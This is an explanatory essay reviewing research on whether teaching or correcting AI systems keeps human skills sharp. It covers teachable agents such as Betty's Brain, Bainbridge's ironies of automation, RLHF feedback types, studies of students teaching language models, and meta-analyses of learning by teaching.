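# Does teaching or correcting AI systems preserve human skill, and does passive approval erode it?

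## What does the question ask?

Many adults now show AI systems how to do things at work, fix the systems' mistakes and mark their answers. The question is whether this keeps up the person's own expertise, and whether merely approving what an AI produces lets that expertise decay. Schoolchildren have been studied in a similar position. In *Teachable Agents and the Protégé Effect*, Chase, Chin and colleagues (2009) found that children put more effort into learning when they were teaching a software character, which reasons from what it has been taught, than when they were learning for themselves. This is known as the protégé effect. Other relevant evidence comes from educational psychology, studies of industrial automation and recent research on AI assistance.

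Two programmers supervise the same coding AI. One reads each change the AI proposes, finds what is wrong, and explains how to fix it and why. The other glances at each change and clicks "accept". A year later, the AI is unavailable and a program is failing. The question is which programmer can still find the bug.

Even if the programmer who explains turns out to be the better debugger, as most people would expect, that would not show that explaining preserved her skill. She may have been better all along, since people have to see faults before they can point them out. She may have kept her skill because of code she wrote by hand that year. Her skill may also have declined, only more slowly than her colleague's. To find out whether explaining made the difference, one would have to test both programmers at the start, randomly assign one to explain faults and the other to approve the AI's work,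 and test both again without the AI.

The question also combines two claims. The preservation claim is that people who teach or correct an AI keep their domain skill, meaning the ability to do or judge the work of a field such as programming or reading scans. The erosion claim is that people who only approve an AI's output lose that skill. Either claim could be true without the other. Correcting an AI could be too limited as practice to maintain skill, in which case both groups would lose it. Or approving output could be harmless to someone who still writes plenty of code unaided, if skill is lost through missed practice rather than through approval itself.

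### From extra effort to lasting skill

The protégé effect, strictly defined, concerns the effort people make when they teach, and includes neither claim. Popular accounts define it more broadly. The Stanford Graduate School of Education describes it as the idea that students "will work harder, reason better, and ultimately understand more" when they teach. This definition assumes that working harder leads to understanding more, which it doesn't always do. A programmer who spends an afternoon rewording her instructions until the AI follows them has worked hard to teach it, but has only practised rewording instructions. It is clearer to use "protégé effect" for the effort and "learning by teaching" for any gain in the teacher's own knowledge, whether it comes from preparing to teach, explaining, or dealing with the pupil.

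A gain in knowledge does not by itself show that teaching or correcting AI systems preserves skill. Schoolchildren who teach a software character about biology are acquiring knowledge they do not yet have, which is skill formation. The experienced programmer already knows how to debug and needs to keep that ability, which is skill retention. Either can happen without the other. An expert who explains a familiar fix for the hundredth time learns nothing new, but the repetition may be what keeps her able to recall it. A novice may learn a good deal from explaining something once and forget it within a few months. Evidence about formation therefore bears on retention only with a further argument about what the two have in common.

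Most of the names for the corresponding failures come from medicine. Natali, Marconi and colleagues (2025), in *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine*, distinguish deskilling, in which doctors lose competence through lack of practice, from "upskilling inhibition", in which trainees never meet the cases that would have taught them. Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, call the trainees' failure "never-skilling" and add "mis-skilling", in which people acquire a flawed competence that looks like real learning. Each failure needs a different test. Deskilling shows up as a decline from an earlier measurement, while detecting never-skilling requires a comparison with trainees who learned without the AI. Mis-skilling is a particular problem for the claim that correcting AI preserves skill, because a person can confidently "correct" sound output and, if nobody objects, end up practising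 the mistake.

Natali and colleagues also caution that AI does not erode skill uniformly. As doctors move from making diagnoses to validating an AI's recommendations, some of their skills may change rather than disappear. This is plausible, and a reason to specify which skill is being discussed. For example, someone can become very good at managing a coding AI while becoming a worse programmer.

Answering the question therefore requires measuring unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task without the AI. Ordinary work records do not measure this. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that learners can use the same tool for two different modes of practice, so what they produce can hide how skilled they are. Our two programmers might deliver equally good software all year, but their output would show how well each works with the AI, not which of them could find the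 bug without it.

### What a supervisor actually does

Some ways of teaching an AI require much more of the teacher than others. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and classified the feedback in them along nine dimensions. The distinction most useful here is between instructing an AI (conveying what it should do) and evaluating it (conveying how well it did). Corrections are a form of instruction and require what the paper calls "generative human processing," because the person has to imagine a better course of action than the one in front of them.

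The table below lists seven common acts, from most to least demanding. In the running example, an AI has written a function that averages a list of numbers and crashes when the list is empty.

| Act | What the person must supply | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrating the task | A whole solution | Writes the function herself |
| Correcting with a reason | The fault, the repair, and why the repair works | Adds a test for an empty list and explains that the code otherwise divides by zero |
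| Correcting without a reason | The fault and the repair | Adds the test |
| Writing a critique | The fault, in words | Notes that the function fails on an empty list |
| Choosing the better of two outputs | A relative judgment | Picks the version that does not crash |
| Rating | A mark for a single output | Gives it two out of five |
| Approving | Assent | Clicks "accept" |

Metz and colleagues use "critique" for a simple good-or-bad mark, but in the table it means a written comment. The preservation claim is about active correction, in which a person finds what is wrong and says or shows what would be right, with or without giving a reason. The erosion claim is about passive approval, in which a person accepts or rates an output without independently working out whether it is right.

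The ranking is based on the minimum that each act requires, and neighbouring rows could change places in a particular case. For example, a written critique of a subtle design flaw may take more thought than a one-character repair. More importantly, people can do more than the act requires. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the person who compares two outputs as passively observing them, which is all the format requires. But a conscientious reviewer might run both versions on awkward inputs before choosing. That is a check, meaning her own attempt to test whether an output is right before anyone tells her the answer. Her click is still identical to that of a colleague who chose the tidier-looking version. "Passive" therefore describes what a person did before clicking, which a log of clicks does not record.

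### How feedback trains a model

Much of the feedback in the lower half of the table exists because of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they show people alternative answers from the model, ask which is better, and use the choices to train a separate "reward model" that can score any answer. Third, they have the language model produce many answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

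The Bradley–Terry model relates people's choices to scores. If answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the choices people made.

A comparison captures very little of what the person knows. Lambert notes that some early projects let people grade their preference on an eight-point scale, then reduced it to a binary signal. The preferred answer may also be wrong, just less wrong than the other. Developers still rely on comparisons because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. That is a sound reason for developers, but it is worrying for the person's skill, since the format spares them the work that might have served as practice. Richer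 feedback, such as written responses, gives the model more to learn from, but Lambert points out that it is harder to collect.

Not all feedback trains an AI. Many applications have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and depending on the application, the developer may train on these ratings or only use them to compare models. The programmer who carefully explains a fix may be teaching an AI that retains none of it once the session ends. She may still learn just as much, because the benefit to her comes from doing the explaining. But the extra effort of the protégé effect might be easier to lose, if it depends on her thinking of the AI as a pupil who will improve.

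Developers can also use delegated feedback, in which another AI evaluates the output instead of a person. The best-known example is Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic. People write a list of principles, and an AI reads two candidate answers alongside a principle and picks the one that fits it better. Training then proceeds as before, using the AI's choices. Anthropic reported that the model trained with an early version of the method received no human data on harmlessness. In its January 2026 account of its newer constitution, Anthropic says that, among other training data, its model Claude produces rankings of possible responses, which Anthropic can use to train later versions.

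Even with delegation, somebody has to write the principles, and Lambert describes research in which the best arrangement sends the difficult examples to humans and most of the rest to an AI. People then lose most of the routine judgments, along with whatever practice those gave, and the judgments they keep require the most skill.

### Why the answer matters

Supervising an AI system requires expertise. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as deliberate activity to reduce the risks of an AI system, in which people monitor the system and intervene when necessary. In their account, people can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that action is needed and have the control to carry it out. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but a law can give overseers control more easily than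 understanding. If their daily work erodes that understanding, the safeguard weakens even though the formal arrangements stay the same.

Losing a skill to AI matters when the tool is absent or weak, because catching its errors takes human expertise. *When the Scaffold Stays On* grants that routine skill loss looks benign if the AI is always available and always reliable. But greater reliability may make the problem worse. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) describes deskilling as a process in which more reliable systems erode the capabilities people need when those systems fail. It also notes that keeping a person engaged lowers output if they perform below the AI, even while they build skill. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would deliberately give people some tasks that an AI could do more efficiently, to avoid a future in which they can delegate work "but not accurately judge the outcome".

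The worry is much older than language models. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic statement of what some now call the "paradox of supervision". It discusses process plants and aircraft cockpits, where designers automated what they could and left the operator to watch the automatic controls and take over if they failed. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and knowledge to diagnose the fault, and watching exercises neither. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent long enough monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Yet the operator will probably take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual.

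Of Bainbridge's arguments, her account of knowledge applies most directly to programmers. People recall knowledge more efficiently when they use it often, and an operator's working knowledge of a plant "develops only through use and feedback about its effectiveness". Classroom teaching without practical exercises will not replace that experience. Bainbridge reported an existing concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of their monitors, who had once run the plants by hand, and that nobody could expect later generations of operators to have those skills. Newer terms for these two problems are deskilling, when veterans lose skills they had, and never-skilling, when their successors never acquire them.

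Bainbridge doubted that the operator could even judge whether the computer is deciding well. The computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can only ask whether its decisions seem acceptable. And if designers brought in the computer because human judgment was inadequate, it is unclear why that judgment should be good enough to decide what is acceptable. Giving the operator a task is not enough either. Operators were traditionally made to keep a written log of readings to hold their attention, but she observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The same objection applies to an "accept" button, which people can press without considering the decision.

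Bainbridge's argument, supported by scattered studies, is about people who watch machines, not people who correct them. Still, her two conditions for keeping a skill, use and feedback, provide a definite test of the claim that correcting AI preserves skill. A programmer who works out a repair uses her knowledge, and if she then runs the repaired code, she finds out whether she was right. If she types the correction and moves on, she gets no feedback. A colleague who clicks "accept" without judging the code may eventually get some feedback when the program fails, but he will have no judgment of his own to check against it.

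## Do people learn from teaching a machine?

Bainbridge thought that a skill needs use and feedback. Schoolchildren get both from Betty's Brain, the program in which Chase and colleagues found the protégé effect. Researchers call software pupils like this one teachable agents. Newer programs in which people teach language models keep the idea of a pupil but drop most of the other mechanisms in Betty's Brain.

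### How Betty's Brain works

A child begins by naming a character and choosing its looks, then teaches it by drawing a map of causes and effects. The map's nodes are quantities, such as "blood flow to skin", "heat release" and "body temperature". Each arrow between two nodes shows whether a rise in one quantity raises or lowers the other. In the fever lesson that Chase and colleagues used, the children worked out the arrows from a one-page passage. In one mechanism it describes, the brain raises its temperature set point, less blood flows to the skin, less heat escapes, and the body warms up.

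The child can then pick a question from a menu, such as what happens to body temperature if the set point rises. The program finds a path through the map and follows it one arrow at a time, lighting up each node. A higher set point lowers blood flow, which reduces heat release. Since heat release lowers body temperature, reducing it makes the body warmer. If the child has drawn the last arrow wrongly, so that heat release raises body temperature, the character concludes that a higher set point cools the body. The child can find the wrong arrow by following the lit path.

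The program always follows the map's arrows correctly, so a wrong answer means that an arrow is wrong or missing. The child can also submit the map to a quiz, which compares its answers with those from a hidden expert map. If the quiz shows an error, the lit path helps the child find it. The character uses only what the child has put in, so its errors are the child's own, and the child has to go back to the reading to fix them.

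### More effort, and sometimes more learning

Chase and colleagues gave two groups the same program but described it differently to each, to separate the effect of teaching from the effect of using the software. Their first study involved 62 eighth-graders over two 50-minute class periods. One group heard that they were teaching an agent. The other heard that the character represented them and that they were drawing the map for their own learning. The researchers assigned half-classes to each version and balanced the groups on earlier science marks. The children were also free to chat online or play a quiz game instead of reading or drawing their maps.

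The children who believed they were teaching spent a larger share of their time on learning, and nearly twice as long on the reading passage. They edited their maps about 13 times a day, compared with 8 in the other group, and submitted them to the quiz about four times, compared with two. Part of the difference on the second day arose because their agents were by then playing the quiz game for them, so a better map won more points, whereas the other children answered the game's questions themselves. But the gap in reading time was widest on the first day, before the children knew that their agents would compete.

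On the third day everyone took a written test. The teaching group did better on the harder questions, which required children to combine facts or apply them to new cases, such as explaining why a dry nose might mean that a dog has a fever. Children with low science marks gained most. On the application questions, low achievers who had taught an agent did as well as high achievers who had not. By the second day, the maps made by low achievers in the teaching group gave correct answers to 28.5 per cent of the possible questions, against 9.9 per cent for low achievers in the other group. The size of the low achievers' advantage on the test is uncertain, because the analysis covered 57 children, or about 14 in each group when split by condition and marks.

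The second study was smaller and had a different outcome. Twenty-four fifth-graders from a high-performing private school each spent about an hour with the program, thinking aloud while they played the quiz game. They then had the chance to revise before what they expected to be a harder round. Every child in the teaching group did so, compared with 64 per cent of the others. Among the children who revised, those in the teaching group spent 8.6 minutes on it, compared with 2.5 for the others. Yet on the oral test that followed, the teaching group averaged 0.85 points out of 2 per question and the other group 0.95, which was not a significant difference. The two groups' effort was also harder to compare than in the first study, because the researchers had switched off the map's reasoning for the children without a pupil, who could therefore do less with their maps.

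Chase and colleagues had "minimal expectation of finding learning differences" because the children used the software for only one to three hours. The second study also gave fifth-graders material designed for eighth-graders. The null result is therefore weak evidence against learning by teaching. Effort rose in both studies but knowledge rose in only one, so the paper's firm finding is about effort.

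### Why children work harder for a pupil

In the think-aloud recordings, the children knew that the character was a program, but they spoke of it as a partly independent mind they were responsible for. "Whoa, I really need to teach him more," said one. Chase and colleagues argue that this sense of responsibility moves children to study on the character's behalf. That would explain why the children in the first study read more from the start, before any success or failure.

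Teaching an agent may also protect a child's ego. After a wrong answer, 60 per cent of the children with agents voiced some negative emotion at least once, against 7 per cent of those without. They also made more remarks about who was responsible, 1.67 per failed question against 0.65, and spread the blame between the agent, themselves and their teaching. On this account, children who can share the blame are more willing to look closely at a mistake than children who fail alone. That might be why low achievers, who have failed more often, benefited most.

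Finally, the agent lets children see that knowledge can be revised. Chase and colleagues draw on the psychologist Carol Dweck's distinction between people who think intelligence is fixed and those who think effort can change it. Even a child who thinks her own intelligence is fixed can see that her agent will improve if she corrects its map. A child studying for herself may not know what to change, or may doubt that changing anything would help.

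These explanations fit the recordings, but the experiments did not test them separately, and Chase and colleagues call for further research. They propose comparing children who believe they are teaching a character with children who believe they are writing a computer program. If the social explanation is right, the programmers should feel less responsible and try less hard. The result would be directly relevant to adults who supervise AI, many of whom presumably think of it as a tool. An experiment by Okita and colleagues (2007), which Chase and colleagues describe, provides some evidence that the belief matters. Adults discussed fever with a scripted character in virtual reality, and those who believed another person was controlling the character learned more than those who believed it was a program, although both groups heard the same words.

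### Longer studies and a null result

Chase and colleagues also summarise a longer study by Wagster and colleagues (2007), in which fifth-graders learned about river ecology for two months. One group taught Betty. The other group also drew maps, but instead of teaching Betty, they had a "mentor agent" called Mr Davis, who answered questions by tracing through the maps just as Betty did. The teaching group drew more accurate maps. When both groups went on to study land ecology without these arrangements, the children who had taught Betty again drew better maps.

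This is better evidence of learning than the fever studies provide. The facts about rivers could not have helped much with the new unit, so the children had probably become better at working out chains of cause and effect. They also kept their advantage once they no longer had the pupil. But the study measured the quality of the children's maps, which they had practised making, and it examined whether they gained a skill rather than whether people keep one they already have.

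In a three-week study by Schwartz and colleagues (2009), also summarised by Chase and colleagues, sixth-graders who taught agents about global warming did increasingly better on ordinary paper tests than classmates who drew concept maps in a commercial program, especially on questions with long causal chains. The software may explain this difference, rather than the act of teaching, because the commercial program did not reason from the maps. Only the children with agents repeatedly saw a correct chain of inference.

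*Teaching without learning*, by Månsson and Haake at Lund University in Sweden, found no correlation between the strength of children's protégé effect and their knowledge of history. The 94 children, who were in the fifth and sixth grades, taught history to a "time elf" named Timy. A questionnaire measured the protégé effect, and a test measured the children's knowledge. If extra effort on a pupil's behalf produces the learning, the children who showed the strongest protégé effect should have learned the most.

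The questionnaire scores did correlate with how intelligent the children thought the elf was (0.64, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The children rated two versions of the elf about equally intelligent, although one retained only the latest facts it had encountered and the other gradually increased its confidence in what it had learned. Månsson and Haake note that a general liking for the elf or the setting might explain both the questionnaire scores and the intelligence ratings.

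The Lund result is evidence against treating a warm attitude toward one's pupil as a sign of learning. The study had no group without an elf, so it doesn't show that teaching the elf was useless. It also measured effort by questionnaire, which is less direct than the minutes of reading that Chase and colleagues logged, and Månsson and Haake conclude that their instruments need further validation.

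### Language models as pupils

Older agents take a lot of work to build. *Teach AI How to Code* (Jin, Lee and colleagues, 2023) mentions one that needed more than a thousand lines of code to learn simple algebra. A language model given a paragraph of instructions can play a beginner in almost any subject, so researchers soon began to use language models as pupils.

One early experiment closely resembled the case of the programmer and her coding AI. *Learning-by-Teaching with ChatGPT* (Chen, Le and colleagues, 2024) studied 41 university students who could already write basic programs. All watched videos about the "eight queens" puzzle, which is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none can attack another. Then 20 students taught ChatGPT, in ordinary language, to write a program to solve it, while the other 21 wrote the program themselves. The students who had taught ChatGPT did better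 on a 15-question test of the underlying ideas (11.9 against 10.5, after adjustment for earlier scores). They also wrote more clearly when asked to outline a solution, but their solutions were no more correct than the other group's.

Chen and colleagues think this happened because ChatGPT's code was usually right, so the students teaching it had few bugs to find. Those students needed 1.95 submissions on average to pass the automatic checker, compared with 2.90 for the students working by hand, whose extra failures gave them practice in debugging. The experiment used GPT-4, which today's models have surpassed, so a student who repeated the exercise now would probably encounter even fewer bugs.

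Later studies have compared teaching a language model with quite different things, and how much they show depends largely on the comparison.

Some studies compare teaching a machine with studying alone. In *Exploring the Impact of an LLM-Powered Teachable Agent on Learning Gains*, Jin, Lin and colleagues (2025) taught music theory to 28 Chinese university students for two days, then had them spend an hour analysing a movement of a Mozart piano sonata. Sixteen did the analysis in conversation with a GPT-4 "novice". Twelve worked alone from the course materials; four others in that group dropped out. The students with the novice scored higher on the test (59.7 against 46.9, after adjustment) but reported less mental effort (2.8 against 3.6 on a six-point scale).

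That is the opposite of the protégé effect, so something else must have helped these students, most likely the program's questions. In one example, the "novice" lists the notes in the pianist's right hand, asks which chord they form, and then draws attention to the bass note. The students may have learned from being taught, because the supposed pupil was leading them through the analysis much as a good tutor does.

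The exercise most like active correction is in *Empowering Vocabulary Learning Through Teaching AI* (Uchida, Ishimaru and colleagues, 2026), in which ten university students learned English words both by teaching GPT-4o and without a language model. In the teaching exercise, the student read a sentence that misused a word, replaced it with the right word, and explained the correction. GPT-4o then generated follow-up questions. The student had three minutes for the teaching. Students took tests immediately, after three days and after seven days, each on ten words they had not been tested on since studying them.

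The students tended to do better with the pupil on the two later tests, but the immediate test showed little difference. A delayed benefit would fit the idea that explaining a correction strengthens memory. This evidence is also unusual, since neither Chen and colleagues nor the music study retested their students later. But the study had only ten students, and Uchida and colleagues report no statistical test of the difference. Results also varied widely between students, and one who found the conversations stressful scored 60 per cent lower with the pupil than without it.

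Two other studies took place within university courses. In *Learning by Teaching*, Yang, Pujara and Li (2025) built Socrates, a system in which a student writes instructions that must enable a language model to solve a problem. The system accepts the instructions only if the model succeeds often enough, for example in three attempts out of five. The repeated attempts show the student whether a failure was a fluke or a fault in the instructions. Students in a computer organisation course did four such assignments on top of the usual work. Yang and colleagues then compared 49 to 80 of them, depending on the piece of work, with 133 to 237 students from earlier years.

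Marks rose significantly on the regular assignments and projects, but not on the exams, which come closest to measuring unaided performance. Yang and colleagues suggest that four assignments were too few to affect marks on a broad exam, and they may be right. But the gains on assignments and projects could have other causes. The new students had done additional work on the same topics, and successive classes can differ in other ways, including how much help they get from AI with their homework.

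Kucharavy, Vallez and Percia David (2025), in *LLMs Protégés*, instructed a language model to make mistakes about material from an introductory algorithms course and asked students to diagnose the mistakes. The students who succeeded gained an average of 0.72 points on a scale from 1 to 6. Kucharavy and colleagues calculate that if the whole class adopted the method, the failure rate on the second midterm would drop from 28 to 8 per cent.

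The calculation is too hopeful. Students have to understand the material fairly well to find the errors in the model's version of it, so those who succeeded might have improved anyway. The weaker students, whose failures the method is supposed to prevent, are also the most likely to miss those errors. As with the programmer who explains faults, how well students correct the model depends partly on the skill that correcting is meant to build.

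*Chrysalis* (Arun, Vader and colleagues, 2025) makes a stricter comparison, between teaching an AI and learning from one. In the study, 36 computer science students spent at least 25 minutes teaching GPT-4o one topic and at least 25 minutes learning another from it. They wrote about twice as much when teaching (a median of 565 words, against 284). The median quiz score was 10 out of 10 for both topics, but the quiz was so easy that about half the students got full marks on each topic, so it could hardly have detected a difference. The students had already covered the topics in class, so a harder quiz some weeks later might have shown whether teaching helps people retain what they know.

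The conversations did differ in how often students acknowledged the limits of their understanding or were open to correction. Arun and colleagues used a language model to identify such messages, which on average made up 24 per cent of a student's messages to the tutor and 10 per cent of those to the pupil. They suggest that people find it more acceptable to be unsure when they are the learner. If so, an expert who takes the role of teacher when correcting an AI may be slower to notice that the AI was right.

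Students' own impressions are a poor guide to whether they learn from teaching a machine. *Teach2Learn* (Baidya and Pandey, 2025) reports a pilot in which 87 students on introductory programming courses taught a simulated beginner how to read files in Python and answered the same exam-style questions before and after. The average score rose from 57.0 to 68.0 per cent among 32 students who were mostly from outside engineering, and fell from 44.1 to 43.5 per cent among 55 engineering students. Neither change was statistically significant, there was no comparison group, and about a fifth of the students did not take the second test. Yet 64 per cent of the engineering students who completed the final survey said they understood the material better. Baidya and Pandey suspect that many had answered the last questions at random to collect their extra credit.

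This evidence suggests that students can learn something from teaching a language model, but the good results come from small groups or loose comparisons, and almost all of them concern people learning new material. The experiments also don't show which part of the activity helped; the meta-analyses of people teaching people are more informative about that. The experiments do reveal a practical weakness that Betty's Brain did not have.

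### The pupil must need its teacher

Unlike Betty, which has no knowledge of a subject until a child draws the map, a language model playing a beginner usually has a thorough knowledge of the subject already, and people notice. Before designing their own system, Jin and colleagues asked 15 novice programmers to teach a GPT-4 pupil about binary search, a quick way of finding an item in a sorted list. The pupil began by asking for help but was soon explaining the method itself. One participant said, "He is so much smarter than me." The pupil produced 133 statements that explained or paraphrased the material, compared with 61 from its human teachers.

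The lessons were also shallow. Jin and colleagues distinguished "knowledge-telling", in which someone repeats what they know, from "knowledge-building", in which they work out something new. Of 546 messages, 244 were knowledge-telling and only 15 were knowledge-building, and 12 of those 15 came from the AI pupil.

People usually explain only as much as the listener seems to need. When one participant said that sorting the list "maximises the effectiveness" of the search, without saying how, the AI pupil accepted the answer because it could already do the missing step. A human beginner would have been stuck, and the teacher would have had to find out whether she could explain it. She also can't judge her explanation by the pupil's code, which is correct whether she explains well or badly. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (Song, Guo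 and Lin, 2026) describes how people "may stop explaining, stop checking, and instead accept answers", which turns teaching into passive approval.

Researchers have tried several ways of making the AI pupil ignorant. The simplest is to instruct it to act that way. The instructions for Chrysalis described the model as knowing nothing about the topic and learning exactly what the instructor taught, but Arun and colleagues still recorded a case in which it abandoned the role. Baidya and Pandey describe a subtler failure in which the model stays in character but asks leading questions that steer its teacher to the right answer. To keep the model realistically confused, they wrote an 11-step procedure for it to follow at every turn.

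Jin and colleagues went further and gave their pupil, AlgoBo, a separate store of knowledge, which can start out empty or contain chosen misconceptions. After each exchange, a language model extracts new information from the last three messages and uses it to add to or correct the store. AlgoBo's replies draw only on relevant entries in the store. If there are none, it says it is not sure and asks for an explanation. What AlgoBo can do therefore depends on what the teacher has told it, which partly restores the role of Betty's map. AlgoBo also periodically asks "why" and "how" questions, and follows up if the answer is thin. In a test with 40 novices, a version with these questions and some advice on teaching produced conversations with a moderately higher density of knowledge-building than a version without them.

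Another approach is to change the problem instead of the model. Socrates uses tasks with invented rules that could not have been in any model's training data. In one, students must explain a made-up processor instruction that swaps two values, adds them and stores the result. The model needs the explanation because it cannot infer what the instruction does. Yang and colleagues also prefer weaker models as pupils, and Chen and colleagues recommend models that sometimes get the code wrong.

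The most thorough method is "unlearning", which trains a model to lose selected knowledge. Song and colleagues started with a small open model that answered about 85 per cent of their multiple-choice questions on Python correctly. They trained it on plausible wrong answers to up to half of the questions about selected topics, and used other questions to preserve its other abilities. At the stronger settings, its accuracy on new questions about those topics fell below 50 per cent. An AI coach then explained each mistake, the researchers trained the model on the explanation, and the model tried the question again. It recovered part of what it had lost. Such a pupil would actually lack the knowledge and would improve only with help, but so far only another AI has taught it. Song and colleagues have yet to find out whether people learn more from teaching it.

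All these methods either make the model worse or give it an artificial task. This is acceptable in a school, where the goal is for students to learn. A company that pays for a coding AI wants working code and will choose the most capable model it can get. The better the model, the less the expert's supervision resembles the experiments in which teaching helped.

A strong model may still need the expert to tell it facts about her workplace that it can't work out for itself, such as which customers depend on an odd feature or why the company abandoned a certain design. Explaining these facts may well help her remember them, but she could go on supplying them for years while her ability to find a bug declined.

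She uses her domain skill when the model makes a mistake within the field itself. Here too she is in a worse position to learn than the children who taught Betty. Their agent's errors were copies of their own, so correcting the agent meant correcting themselves, and a child whose agent failed could say, "I guess I didn't teach him that." A programmer has no reason to say this about a bug the AI introduced. She learns nothing about gaps in her own knowledge from the bug unless she tries to find it and fails, and she may never know that she failed, because at the limits of her expertise there is no hidden expert map to check her answer against. If the model is better than she is, some of her corrections will also be wrong.

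A supervisor may still work hard at teaching a capable model. In the Lund study, the children who thought their pupil more intelligent scored higher on the protégé effect, so a capable model could hold a supervisor's interest better than a weak one. But if the model would have succeeded without her, she gets little practice in her field, even if she is interested. To get more, she could diagnose planted errors, as Kucharavy's students did, or teach a deliberately weaker model outside her normal work. Whether this would preserve an expert's skill is unknown, because all the participants in these experiments were schoolchildren or students.

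## Which part of teaching produces the learning?

A person who teaches usually studies the material with the lesson in mind, explains it, and then deals with the pupil's questions and mistakes. Fiorella (2023), in a chapter also titled *Learning by Teaching*, calls these stages preparing, explaining and interacting. The experiments with software pupils combined them, but researchers who study people teaching people have tried to separate them. People who supervise AI do them in very unequal amounts. A programmer who corrects an AI's code may do a lot of explaining, some interacting and no preparing.

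### What each stage adds

Researchers isolate the effect of preparing by telling one group that they will have to teach what they are about to study and another to expect a test, then testing everyone before any teaching takes place. They isolate the effect of explaining by having people prepare and then give a lesson to a camera, with no pupil to respond. Comparing these lessons with live ones shows what interaction adds.

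Researchers often combine the results of such experiments using Hedges' *g*. It is the difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread), with a slight correction for small samples. Suppose exam marks average 60 and have a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of students score between 50 and 70. A *g* of 0.3 then means three extra marks, which would put an average student ahead of about 62 per cent of the comparison group. A *g* of 0.5 means five extra marks, which would put her ahead of about 69 per cent.

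*Learning by Preparing‐to‐Teach and Teaching* (Kobayashi, 2019) is a meta-analysis of 28 studies. Compared with studying without expecting to teach, preparing to teach had an effect size of 0.35, and preparing and then teaching had an effect size of 0.56. Both advantages remained when the test was delayed. The two figures come from different sets of experiments, so the 0.21 difference between them is not a reliable estimate of what the teaching itself adds.

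Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether preparing to teach, without teaching, has a lasting benefit. Fiorella describes work with Richard Mayer in which undergraduates studied the Doppler effect, the change in a sound's pitch as its source moves past. Expecting to teach helped them on an immediate test but not on a later one, when the students who had given a lesson did best. Guerrero and Wiley (2021), in *Expecting to Teach Affects Learning During Study of Expository Texts*, gave the same text to 206 undergraduates and a harder one, about fermentation, to another 214. No one taught in either experiment, but students who had expected to teach scored higher than those who had expected a test, and the advantage was not significantly smaller after a week.

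The advantage was small, though. It accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in scores and only just reached statistical significance in the second experiment. Guerrero and Wiley also excluded 19 people from the teaching groups who did not remember being told they would teach. They report no matching exclusion from the other groups, so the teaching groups may have ended up with more attentive students.

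In the first experiment, the students who expected to teach found the text more interesting, said they put in more effort, and took fuller notes. This looks like the protégé effect. But Guerrero and Wiley tested whether the extra motivation explained the extra learning and found no evidence that it did. The Lund study of the "time elf" similarly found that children's enthusiasm for teaching was not associated with their knowledge.

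Interacting with a pupil seems to add a good deal to the teacher's learning, although the evidence is thin. In a reanalysis of the earlier data, Kobayashi (2019), in *Interactivity*, found that people who prepared for and gave a face-to-face lesson gained 0.84 over people who only studied, compared with 0.48 for lessons on video or in writing. The face-to-face figure rests on four comparisons. A pupil's questions may make the teacher examine her own understanding, and the pupil's reactions may show her where an explanation failed. She may also feel more responsible when the pupil is present. Kobayashi found none of these explanations sufficient by itself.

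A coding AI may interact with its supervisor without helping her learn. If it only applies her corrections, she never has to answer questions about them.

### Correcting without preparing

The benefit of explaining may come from preparing to do it. In 2024 the same researcher published a larger meta-analysis, of 39 studies in which people studied something and then taught it. Overall, they learned more than people who only studied (*g* = 0.27). The estimated effect was 0.48 for people who knew while studying that they would have to teach, and −0.02 for people who did not. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the second group (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data) was −0.14 to 0.11, which is consistent with no effect and with at most a slight benefit.

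Teaching still helped people who had already prepared to teach. An additional analysis covered 14 studies in which everyone expected to teach but only some did. Those who taught gained 0.38 more than those who only prepared (interval 0.17 to 0.60). Preparing and explaining therefore seem to work together, perhaps because people who expect to explain something study it in a way that gives them more to say.

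The figures 0.48 and −0.02 come mostly from different experiments, which may have differed in other ways. The analysis ruled out two such differences, the quality of the comparison group's study method and whether people taught in writing. Experiments that vary both expectation and teaching would be more convincing, but their results conflict. Lachner, Hoogerheide and colleagues (2021), in *Learning-by-Teaching Without Audience Presence or Interaction*, describe one in which teaching helped most after people had expected to teach, and several that failed to reproduce this. They suspect that most of these experiments were too small to detect it.

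If the contrast is real, a supervisor who corrects AI output without preparation resembles the people who showed no reliable gain. For example, a programmer who opens a change she has never seen, notices a fault, and types an explanation did not read the code planning to teach from it.

These studies only partly resemble the programmer's situation, because their participants were learning new material, and expecting to teach could change how they took it in. The programmer learned to debug years ago, and nothing she expects today can change how she learned it. The result therefore applies more to what she will pick up from the AI's code, such as how an unfamiliar library works, than to whether explaining preserves an old skill. The comparison groups were also studying, so finding no advantage over them doesn't show that explaining has no advantage over clicking "accept".

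Some supervisors expect to teach. If a company requires a written reason for every decision, its reviewers know before they start reading that they will have to explain themselves, while a reviewer who comments only when she notices something doesn't expect to. A rule requiring explanations may therefore help reviewers learn more if they know about it before they read the code, but this is a guess because the experiments did not involve AI supervision.

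### Is explaining just a form of remembering?

Recalling something, which psychologists call retrieval practice, strengthens the memory of it more than rereading does. Someone who gives a lesson without notes has to recall most of what she says. If recall is the only reason explaining helps, she could get the same benefit without a pupil by writing down what she remembers.

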